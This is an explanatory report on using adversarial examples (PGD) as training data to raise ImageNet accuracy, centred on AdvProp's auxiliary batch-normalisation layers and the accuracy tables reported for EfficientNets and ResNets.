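# Adversarial examples as training data for higher ImageNet accuracy

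## Why training on adversarial examples usually lowers accuracy

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person overlooks the change, but a neural network gives the image a wrong label. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints a well-known illustration in which a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an unnoticeable pattern is added. Most research on such images treats them as a security problem. The usual defence is to generate them during training and teach the network to label them correctly, but on large collections of photographs this normally makes the network worse at recognising ordinary images. Two methods, AdvProp (2019) and pyramid adversarial training (2021), instead use adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and their inventors report that they succeed. Both methods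 reuse parts of the work on defence.

### ImageNet and its related test sets

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. On ImageNet, it means top-1 accuracy on the validation set, which counts only the network's most probable label. This report gives differences in accuracy in percentage points ("points"). Even with 50,000 images, chance affects the measured accuracy, and for a network near 78% the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±0.4 points. Two networks tested on the same images share some of this random variation, so a smaller difference between them can be real, but a difference of 0.1 points from a single training run is very weak evidence of a real difference.

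A large network can overfit, which means it fits the peculiarities of its training images and does worse on new ones. The common remedy is data augmentation. The training program randomly flips, crops, rotates or recolours each photograph and keeps the label, so the network rarely trains on the same pixels twice. Standard training, the baseline for every gain and loss in accuracy here, uses this augmentation but no adversarial examples.

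Researchers also test ImageNet networks on related image sets. Most of these sets measure robustness to distribution shift, which is accuracy on images that differ from the training images for reasons other than an attack. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that someone has altered to fool the network.

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Validation images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five severities |
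| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unmodified photographs, chosen because they are hard to classify |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 black-and-white drawings |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Images with their local texture replaced and their overall shapes kept |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by a procedure close to the original one |
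| ImageNet-ReaL | The original validation images with corrected labels, sometimes several per image |

The images in ImageNet-A are unperturbed, although the "A" stands for adversarial. The measure for ImageNet-C is mean corruption error (mCE). For each of 15 kinds of corruption, the network's error is divided by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and mCE is the average of these ratios. Lower is better, and a one-unit fall in mCE is not equivalent to a one-point gain in accuracy. These sets can be very hard. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced AdvProp, reports that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reaches 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet but only 8.0% on Stylized-ImageNet and 3.1% on ImageNet-A.

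### Computing an adversarial example

Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and uses it to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attack instead holds the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixel values so that the loss rises.

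Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes one step and moves every pixel value by the full perturbation size ε, the largest change that the attack may make to any value on the scale from 0 to 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

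Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to the edge of its permitted range. Value-clipping, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, also keeps each value between 0 and 255. With ε = 4 and α = 1, a step in the middle of an attack might treat three pixel values as follows.

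| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 60 | 253 |
| Permitted range | 116 to 124 | 56 to 64 | 249 to 255 |
| Value before the step | 121 | 56 | 255 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.020 | −0.310 | +0.001 |
| Value after moving by 1 | 122 | 55 | 256 |
| Value after projection and clipping | 122 | 56 | 255 |

The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it pushes pixel 3 as hard as pixel 2, even though pixel 3 has a much smaller gradient. Pixel 2 is already at the edge of its range and stays there. PGD-K is an attack of K such steps, usually starting from a random point within the permitted range. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so these attacks add a lot of computation to training.

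Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that few attacks using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which has since become the usual attack.

### Three training objectives

Standard training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training images:

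$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Adversarial-only training, the form of defence that Mądry and colleagues set out, replaces each image with the worst version of it that an attacker could produce. With δ for the perturbation, and no entry of δ larger than ε, the objective becomes a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

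In practice PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximum for every batch of images, and the training program then updates the parameters on the result. Mixed training keeps the clean images and adds the two losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

### Batch normalisation

Most convolutional networks contain a layer called batch normalisation (BN), which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015). It rescales each feature, that is, each of the intermediate quantities that the network computes from an image. For a feature value h,

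$$\text{BN}(h) = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+c}}+\beta$$

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The other four quantities fall into two pairs. The mean μ_B and variance σ_B² are batch statistics: the layer calculates them afresh from whichever images it is processing together. The scale γ and shift β are learned parameters, which training adjusts slowly and which apply to every image alike.

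Suppose four images in a batch give the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their variance is 5, so normalisation turns the 8 into about 1.34, and with γ = 2 and β = 1 the layer outputs 3.68. If the same image is in a batch with values 8, 10, 12 and 14, its 8 becomes −1.34 and the output is −1.68. During training, the network's output for an image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. After training, this dependence disappears because the layer uses running averages instead of batch statistics. AdvProp's main change to mixed training is at this layer.

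### The losses before AdvProp

It was reasonable to expect training on adversarial examples to improve accuracy. They are extra training images with correct labels, altered in the ways most likely to make the network misclassify them, so they can be seen as a particularly strong kind of data augmentation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found a lower test error on a small dataset of handwritten digits after training on them.

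On ImageNet, however, mixed training lowered accuracy on clean images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions, and gave each adversarial image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. The attack took a single step towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper variant of the network. Kurakin and colleagues drew the perturbation size, ε, at random for each image, from a distribution whose average works out at just under 6. Xie and colleagues describe this earlier work as using ε = 16, which was only the upper limit.

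They also varied the number of adversarial images in the batch.

| Adversarial images out of 32 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 78.2 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Accuracy under one-step attack, ε = 16 (%) | 29.7 | 65.8 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 75.8 |

Including four adversarial images in each batch more than doubled accuracy under this attack, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. The loss grew as the number of clean images fell, reaching 1.9 points when there were none. Multi-step attacks still defeated the networks. When Kurakin and colleagues used multi-step examples in training, the networks did not become resistant to them and lost a significant amount of clean accuracy.

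"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also reports a side finding that matters for anyone designing an adversarial training procedure. When trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method, the network classified 88.7% of attacked images correctly at ε = 8, against 76.6% of clean ones, even though an attack should not make images easier to classify. The paper attributes this to label leaking, in which the network learns to read the correct label off the perturbation. This is possible because the attack uses that label to compute the perturbation, and a single step produces a simple, predictable pattern. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the correct label, or when it took several steps.

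Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it acts as a regulariser, a constraint that makes the training data harder to fit. Such a constraint helps when labelled images are few and overfitting is the main problem. But ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their own training images, so the constraint could raise training error by more than it reduced overfitting. They offered this as one possible explanation and did not test it separately. If it is correct, adversarial training should improve the accuracy of a network large enough to overfit ImageNet.

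### The argument that the loss is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a two-class classification problem in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. One feature agrees with the correct class 95% of the time, and small perturbations cannot reverse it. There are also many weak features, each almost pure noise but slightly correlated with the correct class. With 10,000 of them, for instance, each could have a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages all the weak features cancels most of the noise and is right more than 99% of the time.

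If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06, each lean changes from +0.03 to −0.03, the average points to the wrong class, and accuracy drops below 1%. A classifier that ignores the weak features scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this problem, any classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 19 times its error rate on clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore reach at most 19% under attack, however much training data there is.

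In their experiments with real images, adversarial training also tended to lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network scored 92.20% after standard training. With ε = 8, it scored 84.72% after mixed training and 79.57% after adversarial-only training; with ε = 2, it scored 90.13% and 89.64%. Adversarial examples raised clean accuracy in some cases, mainly on handwritten digits with few training images, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew. Their ImageNet experiments used only a subset of the data, with classes merged into a few broad groups.

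Later papers have sometimes overstated this result. Xie and colleagues, for example, summarise it as an argument that the trade-off is provably inevitable. The proof covers a distribution constructed so that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, and Tsipras and colleagues wrote only that the trade-off "may" be inevitable for real images. More importantly for this report, the theorem concerns classifiers that have to withstand an attack. It does not limit the clean accuracy of a network that is trained with adversarial examples but then used only on ordinary photographs.

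### The price that robust networks still pay

In the AdvProp paper, Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized convolutional network, on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 81.7% with standard training and 78.2% when trained only on adversarial examples, a loss of 3.5 points. They generated these examples with PGD-5 (ε = 4, step size 1), which limits perturbations to 4 on a scale of 255. The much larger EfficientNet-B7 also did worse than its baseline when trained only on adversarial examples.

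The same loss of accuracy appears across many networks designed for robustness. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, with the published clean accuracy of conventionally trained networks of the same architecture. The leaderboard tests models at ε = 4, the perturbation size in the EfficientNet experiment. On clean images, the robust models were less accurate by a mean of 8.52 points and a median of 7.67. The largest loss was 20.51 points, and only one model was more accurate than its counterpart, by 0.39 points. The mean gap between the robust models and the best ImageNet model of any kind is 17.88 points, but that figure also reflects differences in architecture and training data.

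Even the matched comparison is rough. Bunzel took the baselines from model libraries and original papers rather than retraining the networks under one recipe. Many baselines used older training recipes even though better ones exist, which may make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. The robust models date from 2019 to 2024, and their mean clean accuracy rose from 62.56% to 77.35% over that period, at least partly because of better architectures.

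Researchers still disagree about why accuracy falls. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue from a simplified model that once a network has learned one robust feature of a class, training may not push it to learn a second, because each new feature gives the attack something else to exploit. The network then fails to recognise images that show only the second feature. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied CIFAR-10 images that a network only just classifies correctly. Weakening the perturbation on these images during training left robustness almost unchanged and could improve clean accuracy. If that holds more widely, some of the usual accuracy loss does not add robustness, but they did not test this on full ImageNet.

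AdvProp and pyramid adversarial training also train on a mix of clean images and images with small gradient-based perturbations, yet their reported clean accuracy on ImageNet is above the baseline. Neither the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues nor the regularisation account rules this out. The networks, the strength of the attack and the treatment of batch statistics all changed between the accuracy losses of 2016 and the gains of 2019, and it is not obvious which of these changes produced the gains.

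## Training a convolutional network with a second set of normalisation layers

Training only on adversarial examples had lowered EfficientNet-B3's accuracy on clean images by 3.5 points. Xie and colleagues suspected that this happened because adversarial examples and clean images come from different distributions, so a network trained on one kind does poorly on the other. If so, a network trained first on adversarial examples and then on clean images should recover most of the lost accuracy.

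### Adversarial examples first, clean images afterwards

The experiment used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that Google built by increasing the depth, width and image resolution of one small network together. The smallest, B0, has 5.3 million parameters and takes images 224 pixels wide, while B7 has 66 million and takes images 600 pixels wide. Each network trained on only adversarial examples for the first 175 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and on only clean images for the rest.

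After the switch, EfficientNet-B3 scored 3.3 points higher than with adversarial-only training, but still 0.2 points lower than with standard training. The larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points higher than with standard training. The regularisation account of Kurakin and colleagues would predict that the schedule helps a larger network more, since a larger network has more room to overfit.

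Both differences are small. Under this schedule, training on clean images may overwrite some of what the network learned from adversarial ones. AdvProp avoids this by training on both kinds of image at every step.

### One training step of AdvProp

AdvProp replaces each batch normalisation (BN) layer in the ordinary network with two parallel ones, a main BN for clean images and an auxiliary BN for adversarial examples. Both kinds of image share all the other layers.

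1. The training program draws a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. It runs PGD on this batch, using the auxiliary BN, and so obtains an adversarial version of every image.
3. It passes the clean batch through the network with the main BN and computes a loss.
4. It passes the adversarial batch through the network with the auxiliary BN and computes a second loss.
5. It adds the two losses with equal weight and updates the parameters to reduce the sum.

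Let θ now stand for the shared parameters only, m for the scales and shifts of the main BN, and a for those of the auxiliary BN. The objective for mixed training becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\,m,\,a}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, m, x, y) + \max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, a, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Both losses update the shared layers. The main BN affects only the first loss, so only clean images update its scale, shift, running mean and running variance. Adversarial examples can affect the network's output on clean images only through the shared layers. Step 2 uses the auxiliary BN so that the attack targets the same version of the network that trains on the adversarial examples in step 4.

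The program discards the auxiliary BN after training, so the finished network has the same size and speed as one from standard training. During training, the auxiliary BN adds roughly 330,000 parameters to EfficientNet-B7, an increase of 0.5%. Training at ε = 4 takes about seven times the usual computation.

### How a shared layer misplaces clean images

An invented example shows why one set of BN layers might serve two kinds of image badly. Take the earlier batch of four clean images, whose feature values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean and a variance of 5, and suppose that an attack raises each value by 4, to 6, 8, 10 and 12. The adversarial values then have a mean of 9 and the same variance. A shared BN that processes all eight images together finds a mean of 7 and a variance of 9. (The variance is larger because it includes the distance between the two groups.)

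| Clean image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Normalised by a main BN (mean 5, variance 5) | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Normalised by a shared BN (mean 7, variance 9) | −1.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

Many networks set negative values to zero after normalising. This feature would then respond to two of the four clean images with the main BN, but only weakly to one with the shared BN.

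The learned scale and shift cannot correct this for both groups at once. A scale of 1.34 and a shift of 0.89 would return the clean values to where the main BN puts them, but would leave the adversarial values centred on 1.79. The offset also remains after training, because the running averages come from the same mixed batches. The network would still subtract 7 from this feature even when every image is clean. Later layers might learn to compensate for a constant offset, though, so the example does not show how much a shared BN reduces accuracy in a real network.

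Clean images and adversarial examples seem to produce different statistics. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) compares two ResNet26 networks, one trained on clean ImageNet images and the other on adversarial examples, and finds that the running means and variances in the fifteenth layer differ significantly. This is weak evidence by itself, since any two networks trained separately will differ somewhat.

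*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), which aimed to improve adversarial robustness, introduced separate BNs for clean and adversarial images and reported that the two kinds of image induce significantly different statistics. Networks trained on both kinds had been much less robust than networks trained on adversarial images alone, and the paper proposed that sharing a BN caused the difference. AdvProp uses separate BNs to raise accuracy on clean images.

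### Attack strength and network size

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp with ε from 1 to 4 and a step size of 1. The attack took one step at ε = 1 and ε + 1 steps for larger ε. Both standard and AdvProp training used AutoAugment, a set of image operations, such as rotation and shearing, chosen by an automatic search. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| | Standard training | AdvProp, ε = 1 | AdvProp, ε = 2 | AdvProp, ε = 3 | AdvProp, ε = 4 |
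|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| B1 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| B2 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.3 |
| B3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| B4 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| B6 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

Small networks do better with weak attacks and large networks with strong ones. Raising the attack strength ε from 1 to 4 lowers B0's accuracy by 0.5 points and raises B7's by 0.2, while B5's stays the same throughout. The paper tentatively attributes this to small networks lacking the capacity to learn much from strong adversarial examples, even with separate batch normalisation layers.

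The paper's main chart plots accuracy against network size, using the best ε for each network, and every EfficientNet gains. With ε fixed at 4, as in most of the paper's other experiments, AdvProp helps B7 but hurts B0, according to a separate comparison that measures AutoAugment with and without AdvProp against the same basic augmentation. For B7, AutoAugment alone gains 0.5 points and the combination gains 1.2, so AdvProp adds 0.7. For B0 the gains are 0.5 and 0.3, so AdvProp takes away 0.2. The next table gives the gain over standard training, in points, for three ways of choosing ε. Each gain could be off by 0.1 because the published figures are rounded.

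| Choice of ε | B0 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each network | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Always 4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Always 1 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

Picking the best of four results favours AdvProp a little, because the choice uses the same validation images as the reported accuracy and standard training had no equivalent choice. I don't think this explains the gains. Accuracy in the table mostly rises or falls steadily with ε, whereas luck would make it vary irregularly, and all eight networks still score above standard training when ε is fixed at 1.

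Individually, the gains for B0 to B4 are close to sampling error, so the main evidence that the method helps small networks is that all five improved.

Networks up to B4 gain a few tenths of a point at best, while those from B5 upwards gain 0.6 or 0.7. The paper describes the improvement as proportional to network capacity, but even with the most favourable choice of ε, B1 gains more than B2, B3 or B4.

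### The largest networks, and the ResNets

AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%, or about 350 more of the 50,000 validation images classified correctly. Mixed training with a single set of BN layers also lifted B7 above its baseline, so the auxiliary BN does not account for the whole gain. B6 with AdvProp reached 84.8%, above B7 with standard training, while using about half the computation per image. When Xie and colleagues strengthened the attack on B7 to ε = 6 with seven steps, accuracy reached 85.3%.

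The researchers then enlarged B7 into EfficientNet-B8, which has about 88 million parameters. MMPretrain's *EfficientNet*, a software library's documentation page, lists 65 billion operations per image for B8 and 39 billion for B7. B8 reached 84.8% accuracy with standard training and 85.5% with AdvProp, then the highest reported ImageNet accuracy without extra training data. With AdvProp, it also beat a network with 829 million parameters that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The gain from AdvProp was 0.7 points, the same as for B7, so it had stopped growing with network size. Enlarging B7 to B8 added only 0.3 points under standard training, so AdvProp still improved B7 more than the enlargement did.

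AdvProp also helped the older ResNets, all with ε = 4.

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (%) | 76.7 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| AdvProp (%) | 77.1 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Gain (points) | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

At this setting, ResNet-50 gains 0.4 points, while B0, which is about as accurate, loses 0.2. This is probably because their baselines differ. The ResNets followed their original training recipe, which is older than AutoAugment, and without AutoAugment B0 gains from AdvProp too, by 0.3 points. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports a larger gain for ResNet-50, 0.8 points, from its own re-implementation.

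### Conflicting figures for the same network

The paper gives two sets of gains for EfficientNet-B7.

| | Abstract | Introduction |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (points) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-C (fall in mCE) | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet-A (points) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (points) | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The detailed results support the abstract, and Xie and colleagues kept the abstract's figures in the 2020 conference version. The introduction's figures may reflect an earlier baseline. *EfficientNets*, Google's guide to its released networks, gives 84.4% for B7 in its description of the family, and a rise from there to 85.2% would be 0.8 points. A fall of 9.0 in mCE would need a baseline of 61.9, but the results list 59.4.

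Google's guide gives a third figure for the gain, 0.9 points. Its table of released networks lists B7 at 84.3% with AutoAugment and 85.2% with AdvProp as well. But when Google trained the AutoAugment networks, it held back 25,022 training images, about 2% of the total, to decide when to stop training. According to a note under the table, the AdvProp figures derive from baselines without this held-out set. From B0 to B7, the differences in the guide are 0.1 or 0.2 points larger than those in the paper.

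Other developers have converted the networks Google released for use in their own software. MMPretrain lists B7 at 84.38% with AutoAugment and 85.14% with AdvProp, and B0 at 77.26% and 77.53% respectively. These figures agree well with the paper, but MMPretrain used Google's weights and did not repeat the training.

### Larger gains on harder images

AdvProp had a larger effect on three of the related test sets. Each cell gives the result for standard training first, then the result for AdvProp. Lower scores are better for ImageNet-C.

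| | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7 → 7.1 | 13.1 → 14.6 |
| B1 | 65.1 → 60.2 | 9.0 → 10.1 | 15.0 → 16.7 |
| B2 | 64.1 → 61.4 | 10.8 → 11.8 | 16.8 → 17.8 |
| B3 | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9 → 18.0 | 17.8 → 21.4 |
| B4 | 60.7 → 58.6 | 26.4 → 27.9 | 20.2 → 22.5 |
| B5 | 62.3 → 56.2 | 29.4 → 34.4 | 20.8 → 24.4 |
| B6 | 60.6 → 53.6 | 34.5 → 40.6 | 20.9 → 25.9 |
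| B7 | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7 → 44.7 | 21.8 → 26.6 |

On ImageNet-A, B7 classified about 525 more of the 7,500 photographs correctly, a much larger share than the 350 in 50,000 on ImageNet itself. This benefit depends heavily on size: no network below B5 gained more than 1.5 points there. On ImageNet-C even B0 improved by 4.5 units. (For B4 and B6 on Stylized-ImageNet, the paper prints gains of 1.7 and 4.0 points beside accuracies that differ by 2.3 and 5.0, so one of the numbers in each row must be wrong.)

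Even with AdvProp, B7 misclassifies over half of ImageNet-A and nearly three quarters of Stylized-ImageNet. Every network was tested on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet at 224 pixels, because the distortions were designed for that size. B7 normally takes images 600 pixels wide, so its scores on these two sets reflect the change in resolution as well as the distortions.

Xie and colleagues conclude that AdvProp gives a network richer internal representations, including more information about overall shape. The results on Stylized-ImageNet, where local texture is useless, are consistent with that conclusion. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers infer what the representations contain from test scores and do not examine them separately.

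### Comparison with other data augmentation

If adversarial examples are a kind of data augmentation, they should be compared with other kinds. The paper starts from basic augmentation, the standard preprocessing for Google's Inception networks, and adds AutoAugment, AdvProp at ε = 4, or both. Gains are in points.

| | Basic augmentation (%) | With AutoAugment | With AdvProp | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
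| B0 | 76.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B1 | 78.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| B2 | 79.8 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| B3 | 81.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| B4 | 82.6 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| B5 | 83.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| B6 | 83.7 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| B7 | 84.0 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

AutoAugment adds about half a point of accuracy at every size. AdvProp adds less than that up to B4 and more from B5 onwards. On B7 the combined gain (1.2) is nearly the sum of the separate gains (0.5 and 0.9), so adversarial examples must supply something that rotations and shears do not. On B0 the combination is worse than AutoAugment alone, perhaps because such a small network cannot learn well from images that distorted. The paper states that using both beats AdvProp alone on all networks, but on B0 the combination only matches AdvProp.

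*RandAugment* (2019) improved on AutoAugment with a simpler way of choosing the image operations that has far fewer settings to search. It reports 85.0% for B7 without adversarial examples, within 0.2 points of AdvProp. Google later released a B8 trained with RandAugment, and the developer of the PyPI package *(Generic) EfficientNets for PyTorch* measured it alongside the AdvProp version. With Google's own image preparation, B8 scored 85.38% with RandAugment and 85.44% with AdvProp, a difference of 26 images out of 50,000. With the package's usual image preparation, the two scores differed by at most one image.

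AdvProp raised B8's accuracy by 0.7 points, but a better choice of ordinary augmentation could raise the baseline by nearly as much. This does not make AdvProp redundant. Its B8 used AutoAugment, and adding adversarial examples to RandAugment might have raised accuracy further, though none of these comparisons includes that combination. The comparisons also do not affect AdvProp's larger gains on ImageNet-A and the other shifted test sets.

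### Other attacks and a third set of layers

The details of the attack matter little. Xie and colleagues tried PGD without its random starting point, and then PGD without the projection that keeps each pixel value within ε of the original. Both variants used five steps of size 1.

| Clean accuracy (%) | B3 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.7 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| AdvProp with PGD | 81.8 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
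| AdvProp without the random start | 81.9 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| AdvProp without the projection | 81.7 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

The paper claims a substantial improvement for every attack, which is true for B5 and B7 but not for B3, where the gains are 0 to 0.2 points. The three attacks are also similar. All of them follow the gradient, and even without the projection, five steps of size 1 cannot move a pixel value more than 5 from its starting point. The experiment therefore does not show whether random noise of the same size, passed through an auxiliary BN, would help as much.

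A last variant gives images altered by AutoAugment their own BN, since rotating and shearing an image might also shift its statistics. It has a main BN for clean images without AutoAugment, one auxiliary BN for clean images with AutoAugment, and another for adversarial examples. With the best ε for each network, it beat ordinary AdvProp by 0.3 points on B0 and by 0.1 or 0.2 on B1 to B5, but gave no gain on B6 or B7. B0 reached 77.9%, compared with 75.2% for MobileNetV3, a network of similar size designed for phones.

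Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms*, tested this idea by sending strongly augmented images, rather than adversarial examples, through an auxiliary BN. To their surprise, accuracy did not improve when the main batch statistics came only from clean training images, but it did improve, on both ImageNet and smaller datasets, when they came from weakly augmented images. Test images are clean, so if a mismatch between training and test images were the whole problem, clean statistics should have worked at least as well. Separating the kinds of image can evidently help, but matching the main BN closely to the test images does not fully explain why.

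## What the second set of normalisation layers contributes

AdvProp rests on the hypothesis that clean images and adversarial examples come from different distributions. If they do, keeping separate batch statistics for each should make mixed training raise accuracy instead of lowering it. But an auxiliary batch normalisation layer adds a second learned scale and shift as well as a second mean and variance. The AdvProp experiments always add both pairs together, so they can show how much the second set of layers improves accuracy but not why.

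### One set of layers against two

Xie and colleagues trained the same networks with AdvProp and with ordinary mixed training, which uses one set of BN layers. Both methods used PGD-5 with ε = 4. The table gives the change in clean accuracy from standard training, in percentage points. The one-set figures for B0, B5 and B6 are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published differences.

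| | B0 | B5 | B6 | B7 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | −1.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Two sets (AdvProp) | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Value of the second set | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

On ResNet-50, training on adversarial examples lowers accuracy substantially with one set of normalisation layers and raises it slightly with two. On EfficientNet-B7, the second set hardly affects clean accuracy, which is 84.5% with standard training, 85.1% with adversarial examples and one set, and 85.2% with two sets. Most of B7's gain therefore comes from training a large network on weak adversarial examples.

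Xie and colleagues give two reasons why their mixed training helped B7 when earlier mixed training on ImageNet had always lowered accuracy. Their network was stronger, and their perturbations were smaller, with ε = 4 instead of 16. The second reason is weaker than it looks. In the work of Kurakin and colleagues, 16 was only the upper limit and Inception v3 lost 0.8 points, while ResNet-50 lost four times as much at ε = 4. Xie and colleagues also used PGD-5, a harder attack than the single step of 2016, and gave the adversarial images full weight in the loss instead of 0.3, so ε alone is a poor guide to how much an attack disturbs training.

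Network size does not fully explain the accuracy lost with one set of BN layers either. ResNet-200 and EfficientNet-B1 are about equally accurate after standard training, but with one set ResNet-200 loses 1.4 points and B1 only about 0.5. Xie and colleagues suggest that architecture plays a part but leave the question open. The training recipes also differed, since only the EfficientNets used AutoAugment.

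A stronger attack on B7, with ε = 6 and seven steps, widened the gap between one set and two from 0.1 to 0.3 points (85.0% against 85.3%). This fits the hypothesis, because a stronger attack should push adversarial examples further from clean images, but so small a difference could also be chance. With two sets, a network can apparently tolerate much larger perturbations. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, a ResNet-152 trained with ε = 16 and 30 attack steps scored 0.4 points above its standard-training baseline of 78.9% when using the main BN.

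The second set contributes more on the shifted test sets, even for the largest networks. Lower is better for ImageNet-C.

| | Standard training | Mixed training, one set | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| B6, ImageNet-C (mCE) | 60.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| B6, ImageNet-A (%) | 34.5 | 37.0 | 40.6 |
| B6, Stylized-ImageNet (%) | 20.9 | 24.7 | 25.9 |
| B7, ImageNet-C (mCE) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| B7, ImageNet-A (%) | 37.7 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
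| B7, Stylized-ImageNet (%) | 21.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |

For B7, the auxiliary BN layers account for 4.3 of the 7.0 points gained on ImageNet-A, nearly half of the improvement on ImageNet-C and about a third of that on Stylized-ImageNet. They make little or no difference to B7's clean accuracy.

### The accuracy gap between the main and auxiliary BN

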